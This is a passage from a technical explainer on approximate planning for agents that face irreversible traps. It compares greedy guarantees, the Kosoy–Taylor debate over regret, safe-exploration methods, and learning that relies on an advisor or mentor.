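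For example, suppose an agent can install two of three sensors to cover six rooms. Sensor A covers rooms 2 to 5 but has an 80% chance of working. Sensors B and C always work and cover rooms 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, respectively. The greedy planner starts with A because its expected gain of 3.2 rooms is the largest. If A works, adding B or C brings the total to five rooms. If A fails, B or C covers three. The planner covers $0.8\cdot5+0.2\cdot3=4.6$ rooms on average, while B and C together cover all six. The ratio is 0.77, just above the guarantee of $1-(1/2)^2=0.75$ for two picks.

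The condition fails when an item is valuable mainly for what it reveals. Suppose one of 100 boxes contains a prize, and the agent has two picks, each of which can open a box or read a map that shows where the prize is. Reading the map raises the expected gain of opening the right box from 0.01 to 1. The greedy planner ignores the map because it is worth nothing by itself, so it finds the prize 2% of the time, while the best policy reads the map first and always finds it.

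### Independence or limited loss?

These guarantees may be possible because the unknown parts are independent, or because a single bad choice can do only limited damage. The table shows whether each condition holds for these problems and, for comparison, for two of the earlier hard problems.

| Problem | Are the unknown parts independent? | What can one bad choice cost? | Guaranteed share of the best value |
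|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic knapsack | Yes | All later items | Nearly 1/2 |
| Knapsack where an overflow forfeits everything | Yes | Everything | About 0.155 |
| Irrevocable bandits | Yes | The rest of one product's reward | 1/8 |
| Matching, independent passengers | Yes | One taxi | 0.678 |
| Matching, one joint draw | No | One taxi | 0.632 |
| Stopping with $K$ worlds | No | Everything | Any share below 1 |
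| Adaptive submodular picks | Not necessarily | One of $k$ picks | 0.632 |
| Clause game with many rounds | Yes, between rounds | Everything | No constant |
| Independent-set problem | No | Everything | About $1/N$ |

Independence helps in the proofs for knapsacks and bandits, but matching with a joint draw and optimal stopping have good guarantees without it. Independence is also not enough to ensure a good guarantee, since no fast planner can guarantee a constant share in the clause game even though the clauses in different rounds are independent.

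Limited loss isn't necessary either, since accepting the wrong offer in the stopping problem can lose the entire reward. It isn't sufficient, even combined with independence. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games of ten rounds each on the same formula. The games are independent, each with its own hidden clauses, and failing one loses only 0.1% of the total reward. The earlier proof for a single game still applies to the average over all of them, so unless P = NP, no fast planner can guarantee 30% of the best value, or any other constant share if each game has enough rounds.

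The way choices combine better explains which problems allow good guarantees. In the clause game, passing nine rounds is worth nothing unless the agent also passes the tenth. In the knapsack and matching problems, an item or a passenger is worth the same whatever else the agent has accepted. One choice limits another only by using up space or taxis, and a linear program can account for that.

A variant of the independent-set problem allows a good guarantee because each choice conflicts with only a few others. Suppose no vertex has more than $d$ neighbours. The planner can go through the $N$ vertices and mark each one that has no marked neighbour. Each mark excludes at most $d$ other vertices, so the planner marks at least $N/(d+1)$ of them and earns at least $1/(d+1)$ of the Bayes-optimal value. For $d=3$ this is a quarter, however many hypotheses there are. The hypotheses are no more independent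 than in the general problem, and a wrong mark is still fatal under the hypotheses it spoils. But each mark spoils at most $d$ hypotheses for the one it saves, whereas in a general graph it can spoil nearly all of them.

Good guarantees also depend on how the agent gets its information. Inserting an item in the knapsack reveals nothing about the other items. In the stopping problem and in matching with a joint draw, observations are relevant to later choices, but they arrive whatever the agent does. In the map example, the agent must give up one of its picks to learn how to use the other, which a planner that looks only at immediate gains never does.

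## What is gained by aiming for less than Bayes-optimality?

A fast planner that can't get close to the Bayes-optimal value needs some other target. AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Jessica Taylor disagreed about what it should be in 2018, in the comments on the first version of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy wanted to define good agency by vanishing regret, meaning that with a long enough horizon the agent does nearly as well as if it had known its environment from the start. Taylor preferred an agent like AIXI, which maximises expected utility under a fixed prior without guaranteeing good performance in any particular environment.

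Kosoy illustrated the difficulty with a version of the two-sink example in which one button leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, with no way to tell which is which. No agent can have vanishing regret in both possible environments, so a theory based on regret has to exclude at least one of them. Taylor saw no reason to exclude either and proposed giving up on vanishing regret instead, arguing that the criterion might suit limited problems but not decisions that steer a whole civilisation.

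Kosoy had two main arguments for using regret. The first was computational. Posterior sampling is fast and nearly Bayes-optimal when there are no traps, and Kosoy suspected, correctly, that nothing similar works in general. The second was that Bayes-optimality doesn't explain why intelligent agents succeed in the real world. A Bayes-optimal agent whose prior makes it plausible that raising its left arm leads to hell never raises the arm, so it never finds out whether that's true. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets, which hints at a guarantee that holds across many environments.

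Taylor answered that a good prior is no coincidence, because evolution selects the priors that work from among many. But Taylor conceded that there must be some explanation for why a *simple* prior works well in our universe, and that Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't provide it for agents with limited computing power.

Kosoy hoped to limit the theory to environments where an agent can learn enough about each trap before reaching it. Taylor thought this was worth studying but doubted that the real world is such an environment, and objected to treating algorithms that rely on that assumption as safe.

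Taylor's strongest objection concerned trial and error. Suppose an agent using posterior sampling gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial. Each time it draws a hypothesis, it has a 5% chance of starting a war, so after 14 draws a war is more likely than not. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or sharply reduce its probability. The agent's initial policy would mainly suit the more likely hypothesis that war is harmful, so it would lose value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis were true.

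Vanishing regret and Bayes-optimality conflict only for priors under which regret can't vanish, because an agent whose regret vanishes is also Bayes-optimal in the limit. Under those priors, only Bayes-optimality, Taylor's goal, still makes sense, but a fast planner can't generally reach it. Kosoy pointed out that regret also depends on whether uncertainty is represented as several hypotheses or as chance within one. Suppose one of two buttons is good, with equal probability. If each possibility is a separate hypothesis, pressing either button has positive expected regret. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is good, there is only one hypothesis and pressing either button has zero regret, although every policy has the same expected reward in both cases.

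### Expanding what is known to be safe

A prior is learnable if some policy's Bayesian regret vanishes in the long-horizon limit. Some priors with traps are learnable because an agent can learn about the traps without entering them. Kosoy's expanding safety envelope is a method for finding such priors.

The method attaches a list of safe actions to every hypothesis. No action on the list is a trap under that hypothesis, and in every state the list includes an action that is optimal for all long enough horizons. An action counts as known to be safe if it is on the list of every hypothesis that the agent hasn't ruled out. To check a prior, a computer supposes each hypothesis in turn to be true and does the following:

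1. Find the known-safe actions in every state the agent might reach. If some state has none, the method fails.
2. Let the agent choose among these actions at random, and work out in which sets of states it could end up wandering forever.
3. In each such set, the agent eventually learns what all the known-safe actions do. Rule out the hypotheses that predict something else.
4. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be on every remaining list. Go back to step 1, and stop when nothing changes.

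The method succeeds if the agent always ends up with enough known-safe actions to follow an optimal policy.

This check takes polynomial time for an explicit list of hypotheses. A standard graph algorithm finds the sets in step 2, and they don't overlap, so there are at most as many sets as states. Every repetition rules out at least one hypothesis. Sets from different branches could overlap in later repetitions, but Kosoy sketches an argument that they can be merged, because an agent that reaches one state of a set can reach the others too, and merging removes only outcomes better than those that remain. With 100 states and 20 hypotheses, the computer examines at most 38,000 sets.

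Checking whether a prior is learnable *by any method* is NP-hard, because in the clause construction regret can vanish exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast check must therefore miss some learnable priors. For example, suppose the clauses are $(x\lor y)$ and $(x\lor\lnot y)$. Setting $x$ to true always succeeds, so the prior is learnable. Setting $x$ to false isn't a trap under either hypothesis, since the right value of $y$ can still satisfy the hidden clause. If the lists contain all the safe actions, the agent sets $x$ to false half the time, and then no value of $y$ is safe under both hypotheses. The method works here only if the lists leave out the slower choice, setting $x$ to false.

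Passing the check also doesn't mean that learning is fast. Suppose there are 20 rooms in a row, each with two harmless buttons. One button opens the next door and the other sends the agent back to the start. An agent that presses buttons at random needs about two million presses on average to get through all the rooms. Kosoy left open what regret bounds hold for such priors.

### A good gamble

An agent that takes only known-safe actions can lose much of the achievable reward. Suppose it stands at a post that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, next to a one-way door. The room behind the door gives 1 per step with probability 0.99 and otherwise gives nothing. The cautious agent stays at its post and gets 0.5 per step. In the long-horizon limit, the Bayes-optimal policy goes through the door and gets an expected 0.99 per step. The hindsight value is 0.995, because an agent that knew the room was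 empty would stay at its post.

An agent restricted to known-safe actions stays at the post forever and earns 0.5, about half of the Bayes-optimal value. If the reward at the post were only 0.01, the agent would still stay and would earn about 1% of the Bayes-optimal value. So this restriction does not guarantee any fixed fraction of that value. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the natural comparison is with the best policy that uses only discoverable safe actions, and the agent is optimal here by that standard.

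A bound relative to the Bayes-optimal value becomes possible if the agent may ignore unlikely hypotheses. Suppose it drops hypotheses with total probability $\delta$, and the method succeeds on the set $G$ of those that remain. For rewards between 0 and 1, the dropped hypotheses add at most $\delta$ to the hindsight value, so

$$V^{\text{Bayes}}\le\sum_{i\in G}b(i)V_i^*+\delta.$$

In the long-horizon limit, the agent receives at least the sum on the right, because exploring with safe actions causes no permanent loss. It therefore loses at most $\delta$. In the example, an agent that drops the 1% hypothesis goes through the door and receives the full 0.99. If the post gave a reward of 0.995 instead, going through the door would be a mistake, but the agent would lose only 0.005.

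The bound requires a set $G$ on which the method works. Finding the most probable such set is hard, even approximately, as we saw with the independent-set problem, but a planner can still use any good set it finds.

### Being able to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety for an entire policy. The agent leaves a home state to explore, and at a random time someone recalls it. The exploration policy is safe at level $\delta$ if some return policy then brings the agent home with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over the agent's belief. The return policy can't depend on which hypothesis is true, so exploration can be unsafe even when a way back exists under every hypothesis, because the agent may not know which way to take.

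Moldovan and Abbeel prove that enforcing this condition exactly is NP-hard. In their proof, the way home passes through the clauses of a 3SAT formula. At each clause the agent chooses one literal and can continue only if that literal is true. The belief makes each variable true or false with equal probability, so the agent has some chance of getting home if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Strictly, this shows that checking a given outing is hard, since an agent that can stay at home always has a safe policy. This belief covers exponentially many hypotheses, but the clause construction gives the same result for an explicit list of hypotheses if home replaces the good sink.

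Their algorithm replaces the belief by a single MDP with the average transition probabilities, and subtracts a penalty wherever those probabilities are uncertain. Without the penalty, the average is misleading, as it was for the jammed door. Suppose the only way home is a climb that either always works, with probability 0.8, or never does. The averaged MDP makes getting home look certain. If a single attempt works with probability $q$ under the belief, the penalty per attempt is $2q(1-q)$, and the estimated chance $v$ of getting home satisfies

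$$v=q-2q(1-q)+(1-q)v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=2q-1=0.6.$$

The true chance is 0.8, so the estimated risk of failure is twice the true risk, but the estimate never overstates safety. The planner first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that meets the stricter limit. Linear programming does both in polynomial time.

In a simulation of a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, planning took about 6 seconds per step at a safety level of 0.98 and 1.6 seconds without the safety limit. The rover with the limit also learned more than twice as much about the terrain, because the rover without it soon got stuck in a crater. At a safety level of 0.70, the rover learned about 11 times as much as it did without the limit. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reports similar guarantees with less computation for deterministic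 MDPs. Its algorithm starts from states and actions known to be safe and gradually adds others.

Being able to return is a different goal from earning a high reward. In the gamble with the one-way door, the agent can't come back from either room, so any strict safety level keeps it at the post. If we add a way back from the good room, the true chance of returning becomes 0.99. But the penalty lowers the estimate to about 0.97, so a safety level of 0.98 would still rule out the gamble. The method therefore gives no bound on the loss relative to the Bayes-optimal value.

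### When danger increases gradually

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has a safe option but must learn by trial when to use it. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input described by $n$ numbers. It can abstain for a reward of 0 or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to do well on the most familiar input, and its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar.

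Their algorithm always abstains when an input is further than $\ln T$ from the familiar one. It divides the closer inputs into small cubes, tries the policy in each, and stops using it in a cube once the evidence shows that its average reward there is negative. For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the total regret is of order

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}\quad\text{(up to logarithms)}\quad+\quad T\cdot\Pr(\text{input further than }\ln T).$$

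Both terms grow more slowly than $T$. Because the bound holds for every such reward function, it also bounds the loss relative to the Bayes-optimal value under any prior over those functions.

The agent can risk experimenting because mistakes near the familiar input are small. If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single mistake over a million rounds reduces the reward by at most about 15. But Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm keeps regret below the order of $T$ if every input is at distance $T$, because the agent can't test the policy without risking a loss of that size. They acknowledge that no mistake in their model is permanent in the sense used here, because any particular loss becomes negligible over enough rounds. They leave trap states to future work.

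### A mentor who avoids traps

An agent can also get help from an advisor who knows the traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent either act itself or delegate a step to an advisor, whose action it then observes. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that is a trap, and must take an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. The advisor can otherwise be quite poor. In an environment without traps, an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions.

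Each of the $N$ hypotheses describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent uses posterior sampling, but before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action can't be a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, so that it doesn't keep delegating forever because of a far-fetched danger.

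For a horizon of $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, Kosoy proves that the rescaled regret is of order $h^{-1/4}$ and that the number of delegations is typically of order $h^{1/4}$. The bounds also depend on other factors. Ignoring constants, with ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and non-fatal mistakes that lose about ten steps of reward, the bound on average regret falls below 0.1 at around 300 million steps, of which a few thousand are delegated. The running time is polynomial in the size of the explicit list, because the planner solves each MDP once and then updates $N$ probabilities per step.

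This is consistent with the hardness results because the advisor changes the problem. In the clause construction, an advisor who never takes a trap chooses values that satisfy the hidden clause. An agent that always delegates therefore no longer has to find a single assignment that satisfies every clause, and it reaches the good sink after at most $n$ steps even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

In the gamble, an agent with an advisor can do better than the Bayes-optimal policy for an agent without one. The advisor never goes through the door if the room is empty, and otherwise goes through it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ at each delegation. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, if the advisor stays at the post 88 times in a row, the probability that the room is good falls from 99% to below 1%. The agent can then stop delegating and stay at the post. As the horizon grows, the agent's value tends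 to the hindsight value, 0.995.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior. The agent's reward at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the aim is to maximise the product of these probabilities over $T$ steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that using the mentor's answer for a similar situation adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

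Even so, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor would never cause one. Suppose the situations lie on a line of length 1, cut into 10,000 sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help predict it in the others. Each wrong action adds a catastrophe risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent has asked in only a few sections, it guesses wrong about half the time in the rest. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

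The mentor's policy must therefore come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of situations in which the class allows every combination of two possible actions. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that follows a weighted vote over candidate policies but asks whenever no earlier answer recommending the same action came from a similar enough situation. For fixed $d$, and if the situations aren't too concentrated, the agent's added chance of catastrophe is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of a situation. It asks for help about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ times. (Both figures leave out logarithms.)

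Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to rewards in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. An agent that nearly always acts as safely as the mentor also tends to visit the same states. The researchers use this to prove that, over $T$ steps in $n$ dimensions, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, with about as many requests for help. The average loss per step and the share of steps with a request therefore fall like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring other factors, both reach 10% after a million steps with two dimensions, but only after $10^{22}$ steps with ten.

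The computation is also slow. The algorithm in the 2024 paper keeps a list of candidate policies whose length can grow exponentially with $d$. For a million steps, two dimensions and $d=3$, the bound on its length is about $10^{19}$. Plaut and colleagues say their later algorithm isn't ready for practical use either, partly because building such a list takes a lot of computation.

Here the agent's value depends on how good the mentor is. In the gamble, the agent earns 0.5 if the mentor always stays at the post, and approaches 0.995 if the mentor knows what is behind the door and acts on it. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor because it uses the prior and the rewards to choose among the actions it knows to be safe. The agents that Plaut and colleagues study only try to match the mentor, so they don't need to have a prior or observe the rewards.

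### Planning with a coarser prior

Without a mentor, an agent could still replace its prior with a simpler description that it can plan for. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes "metacognitive agents", which can run programs and learn from the outputs as well as act in the world. The prior itself can be one of these programs. Given its past actions and observations, an agent can often easily compute the probability of the next observation, even when finding the best policy is hard.

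Kosoy has sketched how this would work with traps. One part of the agent simulates the prior and looks for a simpler description of what happens in it. Mistakes here are harmless because the traps are only simulated. The other part uses the simpler description to plan and acts in the real environment. In Wumpus World, for example, an agent that learns that squares without a breeze have no pits next to them can explore safely for a while without tracking the possible layouts one by one.

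The simpler description may also leave some probabilities unspecified. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of uncertainty that Kosoy helped develop, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. A description of the gamble might specify only that the room behind the door is good with probability at least 0.9. Going through the door then has an expected value of at least 0.9, compared with 0.5 at the post, so the agent makes the Bayes-optimal choice without knowing the exact probability.

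Very little of this is proved. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* draws on established results about learning finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states. If a learner can run an unknown automaton on any input and receives a counterexample to every wrong guess, it can identify the automaton with polynomially many queries. Kosoy suggests learning descriptions of the prior in a similar way, with the agent simulating the prior instead of running an automaton. If a policy earned less in simulation than the description implied, the agent would know that the description was wrong. But Kosoy has to assume that the agent could also turn this failure into a useful counterexample.

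A simple bound does hold when the coarser prior is accurate enough. Write $\tilde V^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under the coarser prior, and suppose it differs from the true value $V^\pi$ by at most $\delta$ for every policy. If $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy for the coarser prior and $\pi^*$ is Bayes-optimal for the original one, then

$$V^{\tilde\pi}\ \ge\ \tilde V^{\tilde\pi}-\delta\ \ge\ \tilde V^{\pi^*}-\delta\ \ge\ V^{\text{Bayes}}-2\delta.$$

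The agent therefore loses at most $2\delta$. The hardness results limit how often a coarser prior can help. A fast algorithm that could always find one with $\delta=0.3$ and plan optimally for it would come within 0.6 of the Bayes-optimal value in every problem, which is impossible unless P = NP.

Kosoy therefore proposes an "opportunistic" guarantee: if the agent's current belief ever has a simple description that is useful for planning, the agent should find it and benefit from it. This could help an agent that starts with an intractable prior and learns something that simplifies it, but it can't make up for a trap the agent enters before then.

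### Which of these targets limits the loss?

The table compares the methods for agents that face traps. "Loss" means the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value without a mentor, where values range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Loss in the long run | Computation | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only known-safe actions | No useful general bound; at most $\delta$ after dropping hypotheses of total probability $\delta$ | Polynomial time to check a given set | The envelope method succeeds on the remaining hypotheses |
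| Probable return | No bound | Polynomial time with the stricter limit | None on reward |
| Kosoy's advisor | Tends to 0 | Polynomial in the explicit list | The advisor avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally |
| Mentor without a prior | At most the mentor's own shortfall | Can be exponential in $d$ | A simple class of mentor policies and local generalization |
| Coarser prior | At most $2\delta$ | No general fast method for finding one | Every policy's value changes by at most $\delta$ |

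Kosoy's advisor gives by far the strongest result, since the loss vanishes for any explicit list of hypotheses that meets the conditions. But the agent no longer has to solve the original planning problem, because the advisor already knows which actions are traps. The advisor must know this for every state in which the agent might ask.

For an agent on its own, the bounds of $\delta$ and $2\delta$ are useful when the part of the prior that is hard to plan for has little probability. They don't help with the hard clause problems, where each hypothesis is simple by itself and the difficulty comes from having to choose one policy for all of them.
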